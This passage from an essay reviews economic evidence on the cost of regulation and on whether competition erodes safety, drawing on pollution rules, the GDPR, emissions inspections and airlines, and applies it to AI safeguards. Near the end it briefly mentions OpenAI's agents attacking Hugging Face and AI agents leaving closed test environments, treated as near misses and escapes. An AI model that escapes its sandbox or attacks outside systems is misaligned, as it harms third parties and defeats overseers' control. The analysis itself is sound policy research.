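The unregulated factories serve as the baseline. Researchers cannot observe the same factory with and without a regulation over the same period, whereas a laboratory can train the same model with and without a safeguard. The method therefore again depends on both groups following the same trend if there had been no regulation.

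The comparison also goes wrong if the rule affects the unregulated factories used as the baseline. Suppose every factory would have reached 105 without the rule, but the rule led some customers to move their orders from the regulated factories to the others. If the regulated factories reached 103 and the others 106, the regulated factories lost 2 points because of the rule, but the calculation gives 3 because it also counts the other factories' gain.

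### The Clean Air Act and factory productivity

The US Clean Air Act sets national limits for several air pollutants, and each year the government lists the counties that exceed each limit. In a listed county, factories that emit a lot of the pollutant that is over its limit face stricter rules and often have to install particular equipment. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) studied nearly 1.2 million yearly factory records from 1972 to 1993.

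They compared each factory with itself before and after its county's status changed. They also compared heavy polluters with cleaner factories in the same county, so that a local recession would not look like an effect of the rules. Comparing factories in the same industry across counties accounted for industry-wide shocks, such as a rise in the price of oil.

They measured total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour, capital, materials and energy a factory uses. A device that cleans exhaust gas counts as capital but produces nothing to sell. In their model, a factory that puts 5% of its labour and capital into compliance makes 5% less than it could have made with the same resources, which is close to a performance tax.

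The stricter rules lowered productivity by 2.6% at heavily polluting factories that stayed open. Other reasonable versions of the calculation gave losses between 1.6% and 4.4%. The average hides large differences between industries:

| Industry | Change in productivity |
|---|---|
| Organic chemicals | about −17% |
| Nonferrous metals | −6.3% |
| Rubber | −2.4% |
| Pulp and paper | +2.5% |

In the other industries, the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Organic chemical manufacturers lost about $9.2 billion of output a year in 2010 dollars, compared with roughly $11 billion for all heavily polluting factories. Rules on carbon monoxide appeared to raise productivity, but only at oil refineries, which also faced rules on other pollutants.

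Greenstone and colleagues argue that 2.6% is too low, for two reasons they could measure. One is that most of their data recorded revenue instead of physical output, so a factory that made less but charged more seemed to have lost little. For ready-mixed concrete, they had data on both. In listed counties, revenue relative to inputs was only 0.6% lower, but prices were 2.7% higher and physical output relative to inputs was 3.3% lower. The 3.3% estimate is imprecise and could be due to chance.

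The second reason is that the factories hit hardest sometimes closed and dropped out of the data. Heavy polluters in listed counties were about a tenth more likely to close in a given year. After correcting for prices and closures, Greenstone and colleagues put the loss at 4.8%, or about $21 billion a year. That was 8.8% of manufacturing profits. (Applying both corrections in full to their 2.6% would give about 5%.)

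An AI developer's accounts could mislead in the same two ways. If the developer raises its prices to pay for a safeguard, its revenue will understate the tax. A survey of products on sale will miss any product the developer cancelled because making it safe was too expensive.

### Lost earnings instead of lost jobs

Job counts, which are common in public arguments about regulation, are usually a poor measure of how much workers lose. Someone who loses a job on Friday and starts an equally good one on Monday has lost very little. Walker (2013), in *The Transitional Costs of Sectoral Reallocation*, therefore followed individual workers from job to job after the US tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. To avoid studying only the workers who stayed, he tracked everyone who had worked in a newly regulated plant.

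The workers lost more than $5.4 billion in earnings, mainly through time out of work and lower pay in later jobs. According to *Award-winning paper on the costs of environmental policy* (2016), a summary of the study published by the labour research institute IZA, average earnings fell by more than 5% in the three years after the change and began to recover only after about five years. The average worker's total loss equalled 20% of their earnings before the rules.

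In an earlier draft, Walker (2012) found no noticeable change in pay for workers who stayed with their employer, so the losses fell on those who left. That draft estimated the total loss at more than $9 billion, which shows how much such estimates can change between versions of a study. In both versions, the loss was small compared with the estimated health benefits of cleaner air.

### French firms with 49 employees

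A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with its own budget, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, used this threshold to study patents at 182,347 firms between 1994 and 2007. Larger firms are generally more likely to patent, but the share of firms with a patent dips just below 50 employees. Above the threshold, the share rises with firm size again, but less steeply than among smaller firms.

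Firms just below 50 employees might differ from others for reasons unrelated to the regulation, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at how firms responded when their export markets grew. Firms usually patented more, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

The effect is concentrated there because, in the economists' model, the rules act like a 2.6% tax on all of a firm's profit once it crosses the threshold. Suppose each of a firm's products earns €100,000 a year, and adding a fifteenth would take the firm past 50 employees. Its annual profit would rise from €1.4 million to €1.461 million, a gain of €61,000 instead of €100,000. A firm already well above the threshold would gain €97,400 from another product.

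Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules reduce innovation across the whole economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss comes from larger firms each innovating slightly less. The estimate depends on attributing the flatter slope above 50 employees to the rules, but large firms might patent less for other reasons. The researchers did not find the same flattening in data from Britain or the United States, where no such rules begin at 50 employees.

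The rules led to fewer minor improvements but did not reduce more radical inventions. A firm that will pay the extra costs anyway has a reason to try something big enough to take it well past the threshold.

### Apps and data after the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a closer comparison for AI regulation than factory pollution rules are. It restricts how companies use personal data and requires them to protect it. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law caused about a third of the available apps to disappear and reduced new app launches by 47.2%. Using these results and a model of the app market, they estimated that the benefit consumers get from apps would eventually fall by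 32%.

The study has no comparison group of unregulated apps. The GDPR covers any app that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever its developer is based, and Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to find apps the law doesn't affect. They attributed the change to the GDPR mainly because of its timing.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) responded that Google had been clearing out its store at the same time. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it then carried out its first large-scale removal of outdated apps. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in March 2018, well before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, much as it had before the law.

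This objection seriously weakens the claim about a third of apps disappearing. It weakens the claim about new apps less, because Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clear-out can't explain. Something else could have affected both stores, since the number was already falling before the law took effect. But the law clearly had some effect. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

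Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, had a better baseline. Using records from a large cloud-computing provider, they compared firms that operate only in the EU with similar firms that operate only in the US. Two years after the law took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data than the US firms and did 15% less computing. The researchers then estimated how large a rise in the cost of data would explain these changes, and what it did to the firms' overall costs:

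| Industry | Rise in the cost of data | Rise in total production cost |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20.3% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 0.08% |

A large percentage increase in the cost of one input can add very little to the total cost. The overhead of OpenAI's monitoring may likewise be a small share of the total. The rise in the cost of data was smaller for larger firms.

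These figures leave out one-off compliance costs and any effect on innovation, so they don't contradict the finding that fewer new apps appeared. Koski (2025), in *Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments*, found that stricter privacy laws significantly reduced research spending by pharmaceutical and biotechnology firms, which depend on personal health data. An economy-wide average can therefore miss large harms to the industries that most need what a rule restricts.

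### The Porter hypothesis

In 1991 the Harvard economist Michael Porter argued that well-designed environmental rules can make firms more competitive, because firms respond by finding better ways to work. *How can environmental regulation impact markets and trade patterns*, a briefing from the US International Trade Commission, separates a weak version of the claim, in which stricter rules lead to more innovation, from a strong version, in which they make firms more competitive. The briefing gives the example of IKEA, which turned a cost into a small profit by reducing its unsorted waste.

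Suppose a rule costs a firm $10 million a year, and the firm invents a process that saves $4 million. Only the weak version is true in this case, because the firm is still $6 million worse off. If the process saves $12 million, both versions are true.

The usual objection to the strong version is that a firm that could save $12 million would do so without a rule. A restriction can improve a firm's results only if the firm was doing worse than it could have, as with the constrained agents that outscored their baselines. This is possible, since managers overlook opportunities and are often reluctant to pay now for savings later, but it is unlikely to be true of most firms at once.

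The evidence that regulation increases innovation is fairly good. Lah and Kotnik (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis*, reviewed 84 highly cited studies published from 2016 to 2022 and found that the weak version of the hypothesis was confirmed most often. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, which combines the results of 58 papers, also found that regulation increases environmental innovation.

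More innovation of one kind could mean less of another. Benatti, Groiss and colleagues tested this with patents in *The impact of environmental regulation on clean innovation* (*Energy Economics*, 2026). When environmental rules tightened, firms more exposed to them filed more patents for clean technology, and their other patenting hardly changed.

The strong version has much weaker support. Lah and Kotnik found that researchers rejected it far more often than the weak one. In *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, Cohen and Tubb (2018) collected over 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most common result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common in studies of whole countries or regions than in studies of firms. They consider this consistent with the strong version, since new methods may take time to spread. However,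 countries differ in many ways besides their environmental rules, so the broader studies have weaker baselines.

Lanoie and colleagues tested both versions on the same data. *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and…* reports their 2008 finding that regulation increased research spending but had a negative net effect on business performance, as in the example of the firm that saves $4 million and is still worse off.

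Recent work suggests that the effect of environmental regulation on productivity depends on the firm and the type of rule. In *Environmental regulation and productivity growth in the euro area*, Benatti, Groiss and colleagues found no general support for the strong version of the Porter hypothesis. Tighter rules lowered productivity at highly polluting firms on average, but large polluters became more productive, which Benatti and colleagues attribute to easier access to finance and a greater ability to innovate. Mansouri and Tounsi (2026), in *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness*, report that environmental taxes raise productivity and research spending in developed economies but have little effect in developing ones. Gallo (2025), in *Green Investment and Productivity Dynamics*, is more favourable to the Porter hypothesis, finding that stricter rules encourage investment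 in green technology that later raises productivity.

Average productivity can also rise without any firm becoming more productive. If three equally large firms have productivities of 80, 100 and 120, and a rule forces the weakest to close, the average rises from 100 to 110. Lu and Pless (2026), in *Greening to grow*, found that such closures explain part of the productivity gains from environmental rules in China. The rest came from business moving to more productive firms and from the effect Porter had in mind, firms upgrading their own equipment and methods.

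### Forecasts and actual costs

Before a rule takes effect, people can only guess what it will cost. ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018), a report from an American technology think tank, describes industry predictions that a requirement to clean exhaust gases would bankrupt companies. The scrubbers used to clean the gases turned out to be relatively cheap.

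Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, checked whether such errors are typical by comparing forecasts with later assessments for 28 rules, most of them American. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3.

Total costs came in below forecasts largely because the rules achieved less than expected, not simply because regulators were pessimistic about technology. For many rules, the forecast cost per unit of pollution removed was about right, and overestimates of this unit cost were about as common as underestimates. Suppose a regulator expects a rule to remove 100,000 tons of pollution at $500 a ton, for a total of $50 million. If some firms don't comply and the rule removes only 60,000 tons, each ton still costs $500, but the total falls to $30 million and the benefits are smaller too.

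By contrast, rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, consistently cost less per unit than forecast. Unexpected innovation seems to have been an important reason.

The US sulfur dioxide program of 1990 capped emissions from power plants and let their owners trade permits. Suppose one plant can remove sulfur for $100 a ton and another for $400. If each must remove 10 tons, the total cost is $5,000. If the first plant removes all 20 tons and sells its spare permits to the second, the total cost is $2,000. Early forecasts put the price of a one-ton permit at several hundred dollars, but by early 1996 it was about $70.

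Costs fell mainly for reasons other than trading. Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (2000), in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*, found that better technology and cheaper low-sulfur coal had more than halved the cost of removing an extra ton at plants that used such coal. Railway deregulation had made it much cheaper to transport that coal from Wyoming. The program contributed by letting plants switch fuel, whereas an older style of rule would have required them to install scrubbers. Part of the fall in cost was therefore luck, and the flexible rule let companies take advantage of it.

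Costs can also exceed the forecast. In 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that new rules on companies' internal financial controls, under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, would cost the average company about $91,000 a year. In a survey by Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, members reported spending an average of about $4.4 million in the first year. The figures differ partly because the survey covered large companies and included auditors' fees that the regulator had left out, but the gap is too wide for this to explain all of it. The average fell to $2.9 million in the association's survey for 2006, which suggests that companies became more efficient with practice.

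ITIF lists 12 conditions under which environmental rules encourage innovation. Several are that firms expect compliance to be expensive, the authorities to enforce the rule without relaxing it, and the rule to become stricter. Voluntary safety policies meet these conditions poorly. Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten theirs, so outside inventors have less reason to spend years developing cheaper ways to comply.

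### Estimates for AI rules

The most detailed forecasts for AI date from 2021 and concern the EU's AI Act, which was then a proposal. They cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

| Who made the estimate | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| European Commission | €6,000 to €7,000 to bring a typical €170,000 system into compliance, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify it |
| Study for the Commission by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies | About €29,000 per system, or 17%, for a company that meets none of the requirements already |
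| The same study | €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system, for a company without one |
| Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF | €31 billion across the European economy over five years |

The Commission's figures equal 5% to 9% of the system's price. The Commission was defending its proposal and the Center for Data Innovation was criticising it, so each had a reason to prefer its own number.

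CEPS researchers objected that the Center had applied their 17% figure far too widely. They meant the figure for high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5% to 15% of all AI systems, and for companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. If a tenth of AI spending goes to high-risk systems, an extra 17% on those systems adds only 1.7% to total AI spending.

The relative cost of setting up quality management depends heavily on the size of the company. A setup cost of €193,000 would more than double the total cost for a company with one €170,000 system, but would add less than 6% for a company with 20 such systems. This fits Demirer and colleagues' finding that the GDPR raised data costs less for larger firms.

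These forecasts concern ordinary business software, so they are of little use for predicting effects on the most advanced models. The final act also contains rules for general-purpose models, with stricter duties for those that pose systemic risk. A model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. A developer just below that threshold has the same kind of reason to stay below it as a French firm with 49 employees, although a leading developer would give up far too much capability by doing so.

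### Using these results for the alignment tax

The closest AI parallel to the falling cost of scrubbers is Anthropic's screen for dangerous questions, which now needs a small fraction of the computing it once did. Researchers have also found cheaper ways to do safety training. A developer that rejects a safeguard because of its first-year cost may therefore be overestimating its later cost. But the Sarbanes–Oxley case is a reason not to assume the first-year forecast itself is too high, especially when much of the work is testing and documentation.

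Variation between firms matters as much as the average. Most American factories could absorb a 2.6% loss of productivity, but a maker of organic chemicals facing a 17% loss had a strong reason to close, move or lobby for weaker rules. Similarly, a safeguard that lowers scores on general ability tests by 1% could still deter a developer whose customers are mostly biologists from using it, if it often blocks their questions.

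These results may not fully apply to voluntary safeguards, mainly because the regulated concrete plants were able to charge 2.7% more. Concrete is expensive to transport, so a plant competes mostly with neighbours that face the same pollution rules. An AI developer that adopts a safeguard alone competes with developers that haven't adopted it, so it would probably have to bear more of the cost itself.

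## Studies of other industries: did competition weaken safety?

A developer that adopts a safeguard its rivals lack has a reason to drop it later. Governments and firms in older industries have faced similar pressure, and researchers have measured how they responded. Competition weakened safety most clearly in vehicle emissions testing, where customers want a lenient test and other people breathe the exhaust. Competition did little visible damage to safety among large US airlines, which all had to obey the same federal safety rules.

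"Race to the bottom" can mean that governments relax costly rules so that businesses don't leave, or that firms cut safety to win customers or save money. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the other, because a government can keep its rules strict while firms evade them.

### Do governments relax costly rules?

A race to the bottom among governments requires two steps, in which strict rules drive business away and governments then weaken those rules in response. Research on pollution havens, places that attract polluting industries through lax rules, mostly tests the first step.

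Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, found that strict pollution rules shift trade. They studied US trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. In the 20 industries most affected by regulation, the change they attributed to the rules was more than half as large as the total increase in trade. *Pollution Havens* (2022) objects that studies of net imports don't show where foreign production or pollution increased.

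Ederington and Levinson, with Jenny Minier, found that pollution control is a small part of total costs in most industries, so most have little reason to move to avoid it, and these costs are unrelated to their trade. The industries with the highest control costs also tend to be the hardest to relocate. Control costs did have a significant effect on trade in polluting industries that can move easily, and in imports from developing countries.

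The US government did not weaken its pollution rules overall in response to foreign competition. Air pollution from US manufacturing fell by 60% between 1990 and 2008, although output grew. In *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining?*, Shapiro and Walker (2018) treat the rules as a tax on emissions and estimate that this tax doubled over the period and explains most of the fall. Trade explains little, because factories mostly cut the pollution from each product instead of leaving dirty products to other countries. Shapiro and Walker inferred the tax from firms' behaviour, so their estimate could include pressure from lawsuits or neighbours as well as regulation.

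Competition between American states is a better test of the second step, because states enforce many of the same federal rules and businesses can move from one state to another fairly easily. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, studied how states enforced federal air, water and hazardous-waste rules from 1985 to 2000. States reacted to how the states they competed with for investment enforced these rules.

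In a race to the bottom, however, a state would respond only when its competitors weaken their enforcement. A state that carries out 100 inspections a year would cut that number if its competitors cut theirs to 80, but would stay at 100 if they raised theirs to 120. Konisky (2007) did not find this pattern. In his doctoral thesis, he reports that some states weakened their enforcement in response to competition and others strengthened it.

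Later evidence is less reassuring. Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, examined 35 years of enforcement of air pollution and surface mining rules and found the one-sided pattern that earlier work had not. For mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found that economic competition also helped spread state laws that forbid environmental agencies from setting stricter limits than federal law requires. Those laws push state limits down to the federal minimum but not below it.

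A common weakness of these studies is that something other than competition may explain their findings. An agency may take less action because companies are complying better, and competing states may make similar changes at the same time because a recession has hit them all.

Bank supervision allows a cleaner comparison. By law, federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered US banks, so researchers can compare how both treat the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) makes this comparison for 1996 to 2010. According to the published version, federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors. Banks failed more often where state supervisors were more lenient.

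Competition between states may not explain the leniency. Agarwal and colleagues link it to the weight supervisors gave to local economic conditions and, to some extent, to differences in resources. They found no sign that supervisors were hoping for jobs at the banks. A weak local economy could cause both lenient supervision and bank failures, so the link with failures doesn't prove that leniency caused them. But the study shows that a common rule can have very different effects depending on who enforces it.

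### When strict standards spread

Strict standards can also spread. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect". California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and manufacturers met them so they could sell cars there. Other states later adopted California's limits. Anu Bradford, a law professor, described a similar process for European rules in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She argued that it needs a large market, a government able and willing to enforce strict rules, customers who can't easily move, and companies that find it cheaper to sell one version everywhere. Both books rely largely on case studies, which show that standards can spread this way but not how often they do.

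These cases differ from pollution havens partly because the laws apply in different places, either where a product is made or where it is sold. A factory owner can escape a local limit on smoke by moving the factory, but moving doesn't help with a limit on car exhaust, which applies where the car is sold.

The EU's AI Act applies to systems sold or used in the EU, wherever the developer is based, but the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment moved some of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and others from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

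Competitiveness was one of the main arguments for the delay. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules were making it harder for Europe to compete. The European Commission proposed the postponement that November as part of a programme to reduce the burden on business, and also because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late.

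The EU's delay of the duties partly fits the first claim, because a government eased a costly rule while worrying about foreign rivals. But the EU did not repeal the duties, and the same amendment banned AI apps that create fake nude images. The standards were also late, which might have forced some delay anyway. A second postponement after the standards are ready would be stronger evidence of a race to the bottom.

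### Inspection stations that compete for drivers

Vehicle emissions testing provides the most direct evidence on firms. Many governments license private garages to do the tests. Drivers want to pass, and garages want them to come back for repairs.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state set the test fee, so stations could not compete on price. The researchers counted how many other stations were within 0.2 miles of each one. They compared cars of the same make and model, adjusting for age, mileage and area.

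Each extra station nearby raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. About 93% of cars passed, so roughly one in 80 cars that would have failed passed instead. The first competitor had about three times that effect.

Cleaner cars in busy areas could produce the same result, but several checks point to leniency:

- Pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby stations at those that test only their own organisation's vehicles and have no customers to lose.
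- Competition raised pass rates by 0.25 points per rival for cars built before 2001, whose tests are easier to manipulate, and had almost no effect for newer ones.
- Stations in their first year responded about four times as strongly as established ones.

*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a far larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many inspection firms may operate in each local market. The study used over 15 million inspections of older vehicles to compare results for the same vehicle and the same firm before and after a new competitor arrived. The pass rate for emissions tests rose from 90% to about 95%, so the share of cars that failed fell by about half. The change began at least six months before the competitor opened, apparently because existing firms wanted a reputation for easy passes.

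The effect was strongest where one firm had been alone in its market. This probably explains the small figure for New York, where most stations already had competitors a short drive away. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has several competing firms, they also found almost no effect. A study that compares markets with five competitors to markets with six can therefore miss most of the damage from competition.

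They also report that air pollution rose by about 20% after a competitor entered. That looks too high, because by their own estimate abolishing emissions tests would raise vehicle emissions by about half, and vehicles are only one source of the fine particles they measured. The government added competitors mainly where the number of vehicles was growing, so heavier traffic may explain part of the rise. Traffic matters much less for the pass rates, because those come from comparing the same vehicle over time.

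Competition seems to affect carmakers similarly. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that found manufacturers facing fiercer competition cheated more on emissions.

### Airlines, profits and deregulation

Passengers care about air safety much more than drivers care about exhaust, but they can't easily judge how safe an airline is. In 1978 the US government deregulated airline fares and routes, and many people feared that airlines would spend less on maintenance and training.

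*Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reports that the average airline accident rate was 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. In another study Rose reviews, accidents caused by equipment failure, which should have risen if airlines had neglected maintenance, fell by even more. Airlines did send engines to the workshop less often, but the engines did not shut down more often, so a firm can spend less on safety by cutting waste.

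The main objection is that this comparison has no unregulated baseline. Accident rates had been falling since the 1950s and stayed close to the earlier trend after 1978, but better aircraft might have made them fall faster without competition. The government also continued to regulate safety, so we can't tell from the record what airlines competing on fares would have done without common safety rules.

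New airlines had a mixed safety record. From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of death was about 1 in 870,000 flights on the new jet airlines and 1 in 11.8 million on the established ones. But only 3 of the 19 new airlines had any passenger deaths, each in a single accident. Most studies found the new airlines no worse on total accidents, which are more common and so give a more reliable comparison.

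Financial pressure had a clearer effect than deregulation. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating profit rose by 7.6 percentage points of revenue, its accident rate the next year was 7.4% lower (e.g. 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42). This estimate just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which makes it less likely that the link exists only because well-managed airlines are both more profitable and safer.

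The effect was concentrated among the smaller airlines in the sample, and the largest showed no clear effect. Rose writes that her results are not an argument for or against deregulation. To blame competition for the accidents, one would also have to show how much it had reduced profits.

### Injuries at firms short of money

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found a similar pattern across many industries. The study matched injury records from 25,380 US workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries the following year were 5.6% higher.

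Indebted companies might do more dangerous work, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad
- the 2007–08 financial crisis, which hurt companies that had to replace maturing loans
- changes in the price of oil, which affected other kinds of workplace owned by oil producers.

Together, these tests imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow lowers injuries by 8% to 12%. The oil test is the weakest because it covers only 19 affected companies. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplaces became less safe when a company broke the terms of a loan and its lenders pressed it to cut costs.

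None of this evidence measures competition directly. A monopoly could cut safety spending because it has large debts, and a firm with many competitors might be profitable enough not to. The evidence is still relevant to AI because intense competition can leave a firm short of money, and safety spending is easy to postpone when its benefits are slow and hard to see.

### Comparing the conditions with AI

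The cases differ in ways that help to explain their results:

| Case | What customers can see | Who bears most of the harm | Common rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests in Chile | Whether the car passed | People who breathe the exhaust | Yes, but competing stations apply it | Rejections halved when a competitor entered |
| Large US airlines | Crashes, but not the risk before them | Passengers, crew and the airline | Yes, with federal enforcement | Accidents kept falling after deregulation |
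| US workplaces | Usually very little | Workers | Yes, with federal inspections | More injuries when owners were short of money |

Airline passengers cannot easily tell how safe an airline is. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, argues that this discourages airlines from offering more safety than their competitors, because passengers would not notice and so would not pay for it. An airline that neglects safety saves money immediately and may not crash for years. AI customers also have trouble judging safety, but unlike passengers, they see the drawbacks of safeguards more often than the benefits. A customer can find out in an afternoon whether a model refuses harmless requests, but not whether its chance of helping someone build a weapon is one in a million or one in a billion.

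Accidents that customers do hear about may not change their behaviour for long. In the US data Savage cites, an airline that had a crash lost the equivalent of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic. Researchers could estimate the same effect for OpenAI by comparing its sales before and after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

**AI safeguards differ in whom they protect.** Limits on what an agent may do mostly protect the customer, as airline safety does, while a screen for questions about weapons mostly protects other people, as an emissions test does. The Chilean inspections covered brakes as well as exhaust, and Barahona and colleagues found no effect of competition on road accidents. They suggest that drivers who learn of a fault may repair it even if the car passes. This finding is weak support for the idea that competition does less harm when customers are protecting themselves,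 because accidents have many other causes.

**Ease of moving.** AI customers can switch suppliers much more easily than a chemical company can move a factory, and American firms' use of cheap Chinese models shows that they will switch to foreign suppliers. Developers can also leave a market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld its models that handle both images and text from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. A strict government therefore risks losing access to products even if no data centre moves.

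Bradford's argument suggests that strict European AI rules would spread abroad more readily if they affected training than if they only required a screen that runs alongside the model. Safety training changes the model itself, so a developer would have to train and maintain a second version to leave it out elsewhere, whereas it could easily switch off a screen by country.

**A common rule** is the condition most clearly missing for AI. In the two-firm example, an enforced rule removed the advantage of dropping a safeguard, and the airline record fits that result. Smaller commuter airlines provide further evidence, since their passenger death rate fell by more than half after regulators tightened the rules for them in 1978.

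The AI Act requires all developers that offer an advanced general-purpose model in the EU to assess and reduce severe risks, but largely lets them choose how. No equivalent rule applies worldwide.

The studies of emissions tests and banks also show that it matters who checks compliance. If AI developers could choose among competing private testers, a strict tester would lose business just as a strict garage does. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area a single inspection firm, or assigning each driver to a firm. A public tester such as the UK AI Security Institute doesn't compete for fees, but it could still lose access to models if it were too strict and testing were voluntary. National authorities will enforce most of the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, and some could be more lenient than others, as state bank supervisors were.

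Most industries did not relocate to avoid pollution controls because the controls were a small part of their costs. Some AI safeguards are also a small expense, such as Anthropic's screen, which adds about 1% to the computing required. Competition gives a developer little reason to remove such a safeguard unless its refusals drive customers away. But a delay of even a few weeks can use up much of a developer's lead, and the benefit goes largely to people who aren't customers. By these conditions, competition threatens long pauses more than any other safeguard.

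Small AI developers may be under more pressure to cut safety work than large ones. New inspection stations responded most to competition, and smaller airlines' safety depended most on their profits. A young AI company with few customers and little cash is in a similar position. But the largest developers build the most capable models, so a modest cut in their safety work could do more damage than a large cut at a small company.

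### Harms too rare to leave a record

Every study of firms described here depends on counting events that happen often. The airlines in Rose's study had about 980 accidents in total, and her main estimate was still imprecise. Researchers can't use this method to study a kind of AI catastrophe that has never happened.

Suppose a developer's safeguards keep the chance of a catastrophe at 2% a year, and competition leads it to weaken them until the chance is 4%. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe would fall from 82% to 66%. Ten years without one would therefore be very weak evidence about whether the developer had doubled the risk. Customers, insurers and regulators would have almost nothing to react to, and might see no clear evidence of the change until a catastrophe happened.

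Airlines also learned from their accidents. Investigators found the causes, and regulators and manufacturers changed training and equipment, so each crash helped to prevent others. An AI disaster that killed a large part of the population would leave much less opportunity to learn. Newer aircraft were also usually safer than the ones they replaced, whereas a more capable AI model may be more dangerous than its predecessor unless its safeguards improve too.

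Data on near misses could fill part of the gap. The airlines Rose studied reported about 29 times as many hazardous incidents as accidents in the early 1980s. For small and medium-sized airlines, she found a much clearer link with profits in the incident data than in the accident data. AI developers also have near misses, such as agents that leave a closed test environment. Aviation researchers can check whether airlines with more incidents also have more crashes, but nobody knows how well small AI incidents predict a catastrophe.

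Differences in reporting also make safety records hard to compare. Rose warned that careful airlines may report a larger share of their incidents than careless airlines do. Similarly, an AI company that looks hard for escapes and publishes every one could appear less safe than a company that doesn't look for them.
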